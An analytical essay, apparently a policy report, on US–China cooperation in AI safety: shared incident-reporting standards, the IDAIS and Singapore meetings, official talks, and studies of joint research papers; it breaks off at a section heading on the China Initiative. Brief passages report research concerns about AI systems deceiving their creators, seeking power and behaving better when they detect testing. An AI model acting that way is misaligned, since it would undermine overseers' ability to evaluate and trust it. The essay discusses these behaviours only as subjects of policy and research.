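Suppose the same two labs draft a common form for reporting AI incidents. They would have to decide whether a near miss counts as an incident, how serious an incident must be to require a report, and who should receive the report. Knowing what the form asks for would not help anyone train a model. A completed form is more sensitive, since it might describe a flaw that others could exploit before the developer fixed it. But each country could collect its own reports and share only the definitions, or perhaps the totals. Bucknall and colleagues think a common definition could at least make separate national systems compatible.

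Unlike RLHF, the form does not improve a model's performance, and neither does a published risk threshold, so developers have little reason to adopt either unprompted. Cooperation is therefore safest on the practices least likely to spread by themselves, which is a reason to protect talks on protocols even if governments restrict joint experiments. These talks also suit Beijing's concerns fairly well, since people with no access to a company's unreleased models could do much of the drafting.

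The SIRA Act would restrict federally funded collaborations according to the partner, whereas Bucknall and colleagues sort collaborations by subject. Under the bill, an American professor with a federal grant could work on RLHF with an unlisted Chinese start-up, but would need a waiver to use the grant to draft an incident form with Beihang, which has been on the Entity List since 2001. The committee could reply that officials can check a list far more easily than they can judge what a project will reveal, and that a listed partner may use safety talks to make other contacts. These are reasonable points about enforcement, but they are a better argument for carefully reviewing a project on reporting standards than for banning it.

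The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank whose work on Chinese military universities the House committee cites, takes a middle position. In The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, it says the restrictions have had an effect, but warns that democracies could lose their ability to steer technology as well as their access to Chinese research. It proposes "recoupling on new terms", with trusted networks, shared standards and deliberate specialisation. ASPI devotes only a few lines to this idea and applies it to critical technologies in general. It also hopes to reinforce "allied leadership", so the trusted networks might consist mostly of allies. For AI safety, the shared standards would matter most, and Chinese developers, including blacklisted ones such as Alibaba, would need to help set them.

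## The case that safety practice can spread by other routes

In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting on AI safety, and the resulting research agenda lists contributors from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei as well as from the leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. This required no joint laboratory or joint grant. Meetings like this one help support a good case that losing joint research would matter little for safety, though hardly anyone argues outright that such research is useless.

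Suppose an American lab publishes a test for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it. A model that notices may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A Chinese engineer can read the paper that afternoon, download the questions and run them on an unreleased model without asking anyone's permission. If the scores look odd, she can ask one of the American researchers about them at a meeting in Singapore. She would learn more from a year of joint research, but perhaps not much more that she needs.

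Open-weight models also spread safety work, since a developer who builds on one gets the safety training its makers gave it. But this route is weak. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, people can remove the safeguards from such models fairly easily.

Some evidence suggests that the two countries already have similar concerns about AI's dangers. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' papers on their models. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they finished the analysis in June 2024, and the American side of the comparison relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The documents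 also record officials' and companies' concerns rather than their actions. Some of the overlap may come from the shared research base, in which case we can't use it to predict what would happen without one.

The case therefore depends a good deal on the meetings. Four sets of them matter most.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior scientists from China and the West together for a few days to write a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines against developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice that September, they proposed that developers should have to show the authorities in their own country that a system would not cross the red lines, and that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance, according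 to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists also called for independent audits, according to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. IDAIS lists Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, and Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua, most prominently. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal also attended, according to Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). The best-known Western participants therefore work in Canada rather than the United States, and none of the three runs a company that trains leading models. Li also counts a session in London, but an IDAIS list of past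 dialogues, which may be out of date, ends with Shanghai.

No developer appears to have publicly credited an IDAIS statement with a change in how it tests or releases models. Companies did make the Seoul commitments, which included setting risk thresholds, two months after the Beijing statement. The scientists may have had some influence on those commitments, but the timing alone is weak evidence, and nearly all the companies that signed were from outside China.

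### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore meetings more directly involve the people who build models. The first, in April 2025, led to an agenda with 88 signatories from 11 countries. The second, on 18–19 May 2026, produced one with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Chinese contributors came from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, and American contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, among others. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another prominent Chinese developer of open models, are not on the list. Neither is the US government, although a Chinese state research academy and official bodies from Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU contributed. Everyone took part as an individual, so their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything.

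The contributors agreed on research priorities. For example, they want developers of open-weight models to retrain a model to be harmful before releasing it, to see what the worst misuse would look like. They also want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Two of these are that an agent should get only the access its task requires (least privilege) and that people should be able to interrupt it. The report draws on what leading developers already do, so a company can learn from it how its competitors handle agents.

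No developer seems to have announced a change because of the Singapore work, though only a few months have passed. The agenda acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This partly supports the case, because a shortage of joint research can't be the main problem if developers aren't using the methods they already have. But it also suggests that another meeting about methods won't help much.

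### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI risks. China Daily quotes the lead writer, Stephen Clare, as saying the aim was to give governments "a shared evidence base" because they had little agreement on the technical facts. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the second edition, published in February 2026, the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far.

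The US government backed the first edition of the report. It commented on drafts of the second but declined to sign the final version, according to Bengio, the project's chair, quoted in the newsletter article *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). He considered the decision largely symbolic, since the report doesn't depend on American support.

The report contains no commitments for developers to carry out, and its effect on practice is hard to trace, but it may still influence what people worry about. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion held by the Forum for Cooperation on AI in July 2026. Participants thought that views of AI risk were converging across international meetings, partly because of the report and another from a new United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs. The summary doesn't identify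 the speakers, so readers can't tell whether any came from China or from a company that builds models.

### The official talks

At a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls. The two countries later agreed that AI should not control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Geneva talks had no second round, and more than two years passed without an official dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a Tsinghua centre that runs an unofficial AI dialogue with the Brookings Institution, calls that gap remarkable. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual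 Distrust*, Xiao (2026) supports continuing practical cooperation on safety alongside competition.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials next discussed AI in New York on 20 September, at trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation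 On AI* (2026) calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term AI.

For a while it looked as if the talks might cover developers' practices. In remarks prepared for a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers how governments use AI and does not require anything of developers such as Alibaba or OpenAI. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access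 to advanced chips that same week.

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The incident channel is also unfinished. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the questions still open after September: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report and how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel.

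Some of this is normal for a new negotiation. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises a problem that more time may not fix. Presidents can endorse cooperation, but unless they involve agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, they will get "a channel rather than a process". Economic officials ran the New York talks on both sides. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and has agreements with five leading developers. Yet Trump's June 2026 order on early government access to new models gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, makes the access voluntary and doesn't directly mention testing, as Tanner and colleagues point out. An American delegation could describe good testing practice to its Chinese counterparts, but it couldn't say that US law requires testing.

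### A refusal in July

Official contact was picking up, but contact with companies seemed to be getting harder. In July 2026 a bipartisan delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on its first such visit in seven years. The delegates met officials, diplomats, think-tank experts and business representatives, but couldn't get many of the meetings they wanted, including with some of China's leading technology companies. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called that "itself a data point". *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that analysts took it as a sign that Beijing was becoming more selective about AI diplomacy. Razdan adds that many of the channels through which the two countries used to understand each other are narrowing.

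This episode supports only limited conclusions. The commission writes an annual report for Congress on China's military, economic and technological development, and a Chinese company that fears being on the next American blacklist has good reason not to help with it. The delegation also arrived while Washington was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. But staff of several large Chinese companies had contributed to the Singapore agenda two months earlier. This suggests that Chinese companies will still discuss safety with Americans, but in a multinational setting and on subjects agreed beforehand.

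Even so, meetings in places like Singapore don't fully replace visits to a company's own offices, where visitors can ask who has the authority to delay a release or meet the people who run the tests. A researcher who travels abroad to discuss an agreed agenda can more easily avoid those questions. Beijing's limits on travel by AI researchers may also prevent some of that contact.

The US has also pulled back. Besides declining to sign the safety report, it sent only a senior adviser to speak at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Meanwhile, China was building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it that month. If each government focuses on its own institutions, experts from the two countries could meet less often, even if they attend more AI meetings than ever.

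### Did research cooperation intensify?

Li is more optimistic. In his China Focus essay, a runner-up in the publication's 2026 contest, he says that policy cooperation broke down under the second Trump administration but research cooperation on AI governance "intensified". By research cooperation he means joint work on technical knowledge, shared vocabulary and assessments of risk. He thinks it survived because private foundations can pay for it and universities can host it, without a diplomatic agreement or government money. US–China climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on presidential support and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term.

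Li gives fairly good evidence that cooperation survived, but it doesn't show that cooperation intensified. His most durable example is the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019. He writes that it has held twelve rounds and survived two changes of US administration. But the sources he cites for this history date from 2024, before the second change. His evidence from after that change is a January 2026 update to the dialogue's glossary, which gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

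His other examples don't show much of a rise either. IDAIS lists two past dialogues in 2024 and one in 2025, and Li gives no date for the London session. The Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, produced one joint report in 2024 and another in 2025. The first Singapore agenda was new in 2025, and researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026. Li also cites the network of AI safety institutions that China launched in February 2025, but that is a Chinese body, not an example of joint research. He doesn't count activities systematically from year to year, so his examples fit steady activity at least as well as growth. The second Singapore meeting was larger, which would have supported his case, but it took place after most of the events he describes.

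In the other half of his argument, Li expected that there might be no bilateral framework for AI under this administration, but the two governments agreed to one in 2026.

He acknowledges that the research rarely reaches policymakers, and that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view. He is writing about governance research, such as a glossary that can help officials understand each other. Testing a model doesn't require a glossary, so he could be right even if joint technical papers on AI safety were disappearing.

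Li also attributes the network's resilience partly to the people in it. He names five who passed through the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, and went on to organisations such as Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Only one of them, Brian Tse, founded or joined a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI, so the examples are mostly evidence that people move between British and American institutions. Li's explanation also fits poorly with the claim that meetings and papers are enough, since he argues that ideas spread through people who have worked together.

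### What a joint statement leaves out

The main objection to this view is that statements and papers don't pass on tacit knowledge. The scientists in Venice proposed that developers show a model will not deceive its creators. An engineer who wants to act on this has to decide how to tell a deceptive answer from a mistaken one, how hard to try to provoke deception, and what to do if the model deceives its testers in 2% of trials. The scientists didn't settle any of these questions, and couldn't have in a few days. American and Chinese nuclear specialists, by contrast, gave a joint demonstration as well as agreeing in principle.

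One reply is that people can write down much more of this knowledge than they have so far, and the Singapore companion report is an attempt to do that for agents. A better reply is that Chinese labs can develop the judgement themselves. Their engineers are highly skilled, and a team that runs deception tests on every new model for a year will learn which results to worry about, much as an American team would. It might waste some months on mistakes a partner could have warned it about.

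This reply seems right about competence, but it is a much less convincing defence of the convergence argument, because two teams that learn separately might both become good at testing and still disagree about which results are serious. An American lab might delay a release over a 2% deception rate that a Chinese lab would treat as noise, or the other way round. That difference would cause trouble for the new incident channel, because each government would be waiting for warnings about things the other didn't consider serious.

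### What to expect if this view is right

If reading is enough, the number of joint papers should make little difference to how fast safety methods spread. A test published in 2026 should reach Chinese developers about as quickly as a similar one did when the two countries wrote more papers together. DeepSeek and Moonshot should also do about as well as Alibaba and Huawei, even though only Alibaba and Huawei had people among the Singapore contributors.

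If the meetings also matter, companies that send people to them should adopt new practices sooner. That pattern would be hard to interpret, because a company that already takes safety seriously is probably more willing to send someone. The evidence would be stronger if a company that had ignored a published practice for years adopted it soon after its staff began attending.

On either version, the danger would come from secrecy rather than from the loss of co-authors. Chinese developers would fall behind on safety if American labs stopped publishing their tests, and Americans would lose track of Chinese practice if Chinese companies turned down multinational meetings as they turned down the commission. None of this should much affect published risk thresholds, since every developer can already read its rivals' thresholds.

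## How much joint AI research has declined

Joint papers are easier to count than any other tie between American and Chinese AI researchers, yet studies of them seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they report the number of joint papers or the co-authorship share, which is joint papers as a percentage of all papers in the set. The magazine WIRED counted 134 joint US–China papers among the 4,497 at NeurIPS in 2024, and 141 among the 5,290 in 2025. The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but the total number of papers grew by 18%, so the co-authorship share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

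The fall in the share may be due to chance. Keeping the share level would have taken about 158 joint papers at NeurIPS, only 17 more than there were, and counts this small often vary by that much.

If safety practice can spread to a Chinese lab through one researcher who asks an American colleague how to run a test, the number of joint papers matters more than their share, because it tracks how many such contacts exist. The share matters more if practice depends on what most of the lab's engineers are used to, because a falling share means that more of them have never worked with an American.

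China's growing output lowers the share of AI papers written jointly by US and Chinese researchers. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), the other major research powers produced 54% of the world's AI papers in 2021 and 46% in 2025, while China's portion kept growing. Each new paper written entirely by researchers in China reduces the joint share, even if none of them has stopped working with Americans.

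The trend in joint papers also depends on which country's total they are measured against. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, examined about 497,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. The share of American papers with Chinese co-authors grew, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors has slipped since 2017. To see how both can happen, suppose each country publishes 10,000 papers a year, of which 1,000, or 10%, are joint. If joint papers later rise to 1,300 while total output rises to 11,000 in the US and 20,000 in China, the joint share becomes about 12% for the US and 6.5% for China.

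### Fewer joint papers than chance would produce

Raw counts are also misleading when countries differ in size. In 2021, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, while Tunisian researchers wrote only 52. But France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and just 5% of Italy's. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) use this example in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* to explain why they compare the number of papers each pair of countries writes together with the number expected by chance.

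They took about 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database, and another 1.2 million papers that cite them, some from as late as 2023. For each year they built two networks of countries. In the first, the weight of the link between two countries is the number of papers their researchers wrote together. In the second, it depends on how often researchers in one country cited papers from the other.

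They then used a null model, which simulates what the networks would look like if countries had no preferences among partners. For each year it generates 500 random networks. On average, every country keeps its real number of partner countries and its real number of international collaborations, but chance decides who works with whom. The gap between the real network and the random ones gives each pair of countries a z-score:

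z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation across the random networks

As a simplified example, suppose researchers write 10,000 two-country papers in a year, which gives 20,000 places for countries to fill. The US and China each fill 2,000. Since China has a tenth of all the places, random pairing would give about a tenth of the American papers a Chinese partner, so the expected number of joint papers is 200. Suppose the actual number is 160. In this kind of null model, the standard deviation for two countries with many joint papers is about as large as the expected number. The z-score is therefore (160 − 200) / 200, or −0.2.

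Suppose that all these totals grow fivefold, so that the expected number of joint papers is 1,000, but the actual number reaches only 600. The z-score drops to −0.4. American and Chinese researchers are writing almost four times as many papers together as before, but the number is now further below what chance would produce. Because the scatter is so wide, the score could hardly fall below −1 even if the two countries wrote nothing together, so a small negative score can represent a large shortfall.

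Gallo and colleagues found that the US and China have published more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries since 2008, and that the number rose steadily to 2021. But the number expected under their null model was larger and rose faster. The gap also widened under two alternative null models with less scatter. Citations followed the same pattern, which matters because safety researchers in the two countries share ideas mostly by reading each other's papers.

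Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries are holding back on collaboration, but the results also fit a less political explanation. The drift began in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative, and most of the largest producers of AI research drifted apart from one another in the same way. Within Europe, the most productive countries all moved away from each other while building ties with smaller neighbours, and prosecutions or export controls cannot explain that change.

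The spread of research to new countries could produce much of this pattern. In the first example above, if the US and China each added 1,000 papers with small countries and changed nothing else, the expected number of US–China papers would rise from 200 to 375, even though nobody had dropped a partner. The null model accounts for each country's total international work, so growth in purely domestic Chinese research can't explain the result. But the model can't distinguish a researcher who avoids Chinese colleagues from one who has found new colleagues in Brazil.

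The study's set of AI papers also ends in 2021. A paper published that year usually reports work begun a year or more earlier, so the study covers only the beginning of the period in which both governments restricted research ties.

### Countries that work with both

Even if American and Chinese researchers work together less than expected, they might still learn each other's methods through a third country. For example, a team in Paris could learn a way of testing models from a partner in Boston and later use it with a partner in Beijing. Gallo and colleagues looked for such intermediaries among the 30 countries that publish the most AI research by checking whether each country's ties with the US and China had strengthened between 2000 and 2021.

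France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both the US and China. Britain and Germany, the third and fourth largest producers, moved closer to the US and away from China. A large group, including Australia, Brazil, Russia and Spain, moved towards China. Within that group, India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan also moved away from the US. Singapore's shift is a little surprising, since it has hosted the main meetings between American and Chinese safety researchers.

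The findings on bridge countries are the least secure part of the study. As a check, the team built random networks with a second method, which swapped the partners in pairs of real links. For example, links between France and China and between Japan and the US became links between France and the US and between Japan and China. Repeating this many times scrambles the network but preserves each country's total number of links exactly, rather than only on average. With this method, no country converged with both the US and China. France, Israel and the Netherlands converged with only one of them, and Canada, Italy and Japan with neither.

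Gallo and colleagues have a fair reason to trust their main method more, since nobody knows how many swaps it takes to scramble a network properly when some links are very heavy. But their findings about which countries act as bridges change with the definition of chance, and they shouldn't when each definition is reasonable. The growing distance between the US and China is a more robust result because it appeared under all three methods.

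Even if a third country collaborates with both the United States and China, safety practice might not spread through it. The French researchers who work with colleagues in Boston may not be the ones who work with colleagues in Beijing, and country totals can't show whether they are.

### When the growth stopped

Joint US–China AI research seems to have kept growing for a while after joint research in general began to shrink. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found that the number of joint AI papers rose by about 3% in 2021, while Japanese government analysts found that joint papers in all fields fell by 5%. But growth in joint AI papers had slowed. Stanford's AI Index put the 2021 rise at 2.1%, the smallest since 2010, after roughly a fourfold increase over the previous decade.

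Zhang and colleagues cover a longer period, with 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. Zhang and colleagues divide it into four phases:

1. From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led a network with a single centre.
2. From 2010 to 2016, China rose and became a second centre.
3. From 2017 to 2021, collaboration peaked even as political strain grew.
4. From 2022 to 2025, the network went through what they call "strategic bifurcation", a split into two camps.

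In the last phase, China publishes the most, but the US keeps more influence over the structure of the network. The phases are a useful outline, although dividing a gradual change into phases makes it look more sudden than it was.

The Australian think tank ASPI puts the turning point for joint US–China research at 2019. Both the volume and share of this work have fallen since then by ASPI's measure, which gives a joint paper less weight if researchers from other countries also worked on it. The data, described in The Strategist, include more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies, of which AI is only a part.

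ASPI also calculates a "collaboration intensity", which divides the weighted volume of joint work by the geometric mean of the two countries' total output (the square root of the two totals multiplied together). This measure shows a much steeper decline, with US–China intensity moving back towards its 2005 level. But China's growth increases the denominator, so intensity can fall even when the amount of joint work doesn't. If two countries each publish 10,000 papers and share 1,000, their intensity is 10%. If one of them doubles its output and the number of joint papers stays the same, intensity drops to about 7%. China's share of world output in ASPI's data rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40% in 2024, so a good part of the steeper decline must come from this effect.

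Another of ASPI's figures avoids the problem by excluding purely Chinese papers. Nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, and slightly more than one in four do now. ASPI also reports that China's research ties with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran are growing, though the US is still its largest partner.

Defenders of research ties often cite that last fact. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), for example, reports that China is the strongest AI collaborator of the US, Britain and the EU, based on data through 2024. This provides little evidence of whether collaboration has declined, because the two countries that publish the most will usually be each other's largest partner, and they could remain so through years of falling collaboration.

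### A sharper fall in machine learning?

Some parts of AI may have separated more than others. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. In 2020–2024 the US and China were the largest pair, with about 12.4% of all international collaboration. Their share was about 15% in research on the web and information retrieval but only about 8% in machine learning, where both Britain and Germany ranked ahead of the US–China pair. Machine learning is the subfield closest to the training methods behind chatbots, and so to most technical safety work.

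International collaboration of every kind also dropped sharply in machine learning. Li and colleagues measured it by counting the pairs of co-authors on each paper that spanned two countries. In machine learning, under 5% of pairs did in 2020–2024. Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between Washington and Beijing contributed to the drop.

I would be easy to make too much of this.

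The share of author pairs that cross a border depends on team size. On a paper with four authors, one of them foreign, half of the six pairs cross a border. With eight authors, one of them foreign, only a quarter do. Teams grew in all five of the subfields studied, so this measure could fall even if just as many papers had a foreign author. In machine learning, the proportion of papers with authors in more than one country also fell, and team size can't explain that. But the same data show collaboration with industry in machine learning dropping to 11%, in years when companies were investing heavily in the field. Because both figures fell so far together, missing records of where authors worked are a plausible cause.

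### China's partners in all countries

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, looks at China's joint work with the whole world and doubts that restrictions have caused a withdrawal. China's total output in Scopus, a commercial database, grew from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. Wagner gives this as a 54% increase, but it is about 117%. (The new papers make up 54% of the 2025 total, which may be where the figure comes from.)

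Papers without a foreign co-author grew from roughly 464,000 to 1.08 million. Subtracting them from the totals leaves the international papers:

| | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 | +117% |
| Chinese authors only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 | +133% |
| With a foreign co-author | 140,000 | 230,000 | +64% |
| International share | 23% | 18% | −5 to −6 points |

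International collaboration grew 64% in seven years, or about 7% a year, though Wagner describes that growth as very low. Domestic research grew faster. Wagner warns against mistaking "an arithmetic consequence of domestic maturation" for a reaction to policy, and her totals support that warning better than her description of very low growth does.

The international share fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields that Wagner could analyse. The drop was 17.3 percentage points in psychology and 2.7 in engineering. Computer science was among the fields that fell least, by 3 to 6 points. If security rules were driving the decline, one would expect computer science to fall more than psychology. Wagner infers that researchers kept the ties they valued most and let weaker ones lapse. Comparing fields by percentage points is a little unfair, though, because a field that starts with a low international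 share has fewer points to lose.

Her figures also don't separate American partners from other foreign ones. If a computer scientist in Wuhan replaces a partner in Texas with one in Riyadh, China's international share stays the same. Both studies can be right if Chinese researchers kept collaborating abroad but shifted from American partners to those in other countries, as ASPI's data suggest many did.

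The number of China's international papers grew by 64%, while the US share of its collaborations fell by almost half. Combining these figures gives a very rough estimate that the number of US–China papers stayed about level or fell slightly. The studies cover different fields and years, so this is only a plausibility check, but it agrees fairly well with the NeurIPS counts.

### AI safety papers

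These totals are a poor guide to joint safety research, because only about 2% of AI papers are about safety, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which uses ETO's data. If 2% of those were about safety, that would be around 90 a year, so few that joint safety work could disappear or double without visibly changing the total.

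Bucknall and colleagues still provide the best count of safety papers alone. It shows China as US researchers' largest foreign partner from 2017. A paper with authors in the US, China and Britain counts for both China and Britain, so the countries' percentages overlap. The data end in 2022, just as the period of bifurcation described by Zhang and colleagues begins.

It also shows only the American side. ETO lists 11,829 English-language safety papers with an American author from 2019 to 2024, and 6,772 with a Chinese author. Tsinghua alone published 588, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646. Annual output grew by 66% in the US over that period and by 365% in China. Unless joint papers also grew nearly fivefold, the proportion of Chinese safety papers with an American co-author must have fallen, even if the American figures show no decline.

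These numbers are estimates. ETO uses a machine-learning model to identify safety papers, and its definition is broad enough to include a good deal of security work. Its earlier release put the US share of safety papers at 30% for 2018–2023, while its later figures put it at 21% for 2019–2024. Moving the period by one year couldn't have changed the true share that much, so ETO's classification or its records must have changed. There seems to be no published count of joint US–China safety papers for any year after 2022.

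### What has fallen, and what the counts miss

Growth in China's domestic research can lower some of these measures even if American and Chinese researchers work together as before. Separating those measures from the rest makes it easier to judge the evidence of a real decline.

| Measure | Latest year | Direction | Could China's domestic growth alone lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers at NeurIPS (WIRED) | 2025 | Slightly up | No |
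| Joint share of NeurIPS papers (WIRED) | 2025 | Slightly down | Yes |
| Weighted volume of joint work in 74 technologies (The Strategist) | 2024 | Down since 2019 | No |
| American part of China's foreign collaborations (The Strategist) | 2024 | Down by almost half since 2016 | No |
| Joint AI papers compared with chance (Gallo and colleagues) | 2021 | Further below expectation | No |
| Chinese papers with any foreign co-author, as a share (Wagner) | 2025 | Down | Yes |

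The strongest evidence of decline is that Americans now make up a much smaller share of China's foreign research partners. Joint work on critical technologies as a whole has also fallen. In AI, the rapid growth in joint work clearly ended around 2021, but there is no good evidence that the number of joint papers has collapsed. Most of the contacts through which a researcher might ask about a safety test still exist, but a growing majority of Chinese papers come from teams without such contacts.

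Co-authorship is a late and incomplete record of contact between US and Chinese researchers. As Wagner points out, a collaboration that never began leaves no trace. If a professor in Michigan decided in 2020 not to answer an email from a researcher in Hangzhou, no database would record the paper they might have written together. Papers she had already started with other Chinese colleagues would keep appearing for years.

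Scientists who leave the US for China often keep writing papers with their former American colleagues for years, so their departure could keep the number of joint papers up for a while. AlShebli and colleagues found that joint papers tend to draw more citations than other papers, but joint papers vary in influence, so a steady count could hide the loss of the most influential ones.

Researchers may also describe their work differently when it becomes politically sensitive. Wagner compared the titles and abstracts of about 4,000 computer science papers with Chinese authors from 2014–2017 to those of 5,000 from 2019–2023. "Jamming" became half as common in these papers while its use rose almost fivefold in the field worldwide, and "agriculture" became far more common. She suspects that authors were choosing safer words. Yet "drone" and "adversarial" also rose much faster in the Chinese papers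 than elsewhere, and an author trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to add those words. The changes may instead reflect what Chinese researchers were working on. But if authors are choosing safer words, any count that identifies safety papers by their abstracts will miss some.

Much of what the two countries share never produces a joint paper. An American engineer, for example, can test Alibaba's Qwen models without working with anyone at Alibaba. Jin and colleagues found that, in research papers by company staff, Chinese and American firms both worked with models from the other country, with only a modest preference for their own.

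## What the China Initiative and US funding rules did to collaboration

From 2018 to 2022, most of the pressure on American scientists to stop working with China came from investigations and prosecutions of individuals, which made collaboration look risky. The US government is now moving towards bans attached to federal research funding. Researchers have measured some effects of the investigations, because some scientists were much more exposed to them than others, but most of the bans are too new for their effects to be measured.

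### From trade secrets to grant forms

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue people who stole trade secrets or spied for China. The initiative covered universities from the start, but it is hard to build a theft case against a professor because academics usually intend to publish their research, so there is often no secret to steal. According to ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, a Trump administration report acknowledged in November 2020 that joining a Chinese talent programme, which might offer a salary and a laboratory, was not necessarily a crime.

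Hiding a position at a Chinese institution could be a crime, though. Scientists who apply for federal grants generally have to list their other jobs and funding. Leaving out a position in Wuhan can count as a false statement, and if the application was submitted electronically, prosecutors can add a wire fraud charge, arguing that the scientist obtained the agency's money by deceit. Many cases against academics therefore rested on what they had written on forms, and prosecutors didn't have to show that any know-how had reached China.

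The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so journalists counted the cases themselves. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review identified 77. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets, while 23 concerned research integrity, mostly questions of disclosure. About a quarter of the people and institutions charged had been convicted by then, although many cases were still open. ASBMB reports that the government had won convictions in only three cases against academics by November 2020.

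The best-known conviction came a year later, when a jury found that Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had lied to federal authorities about his ties to China and left income from a Chinese university off his tax returns. These were crimes, but not the theft that the Initiative was supposed to stop. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued that treating cases like his as espionage did more harm than good, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*.

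### Anming Hu and the NASA grant

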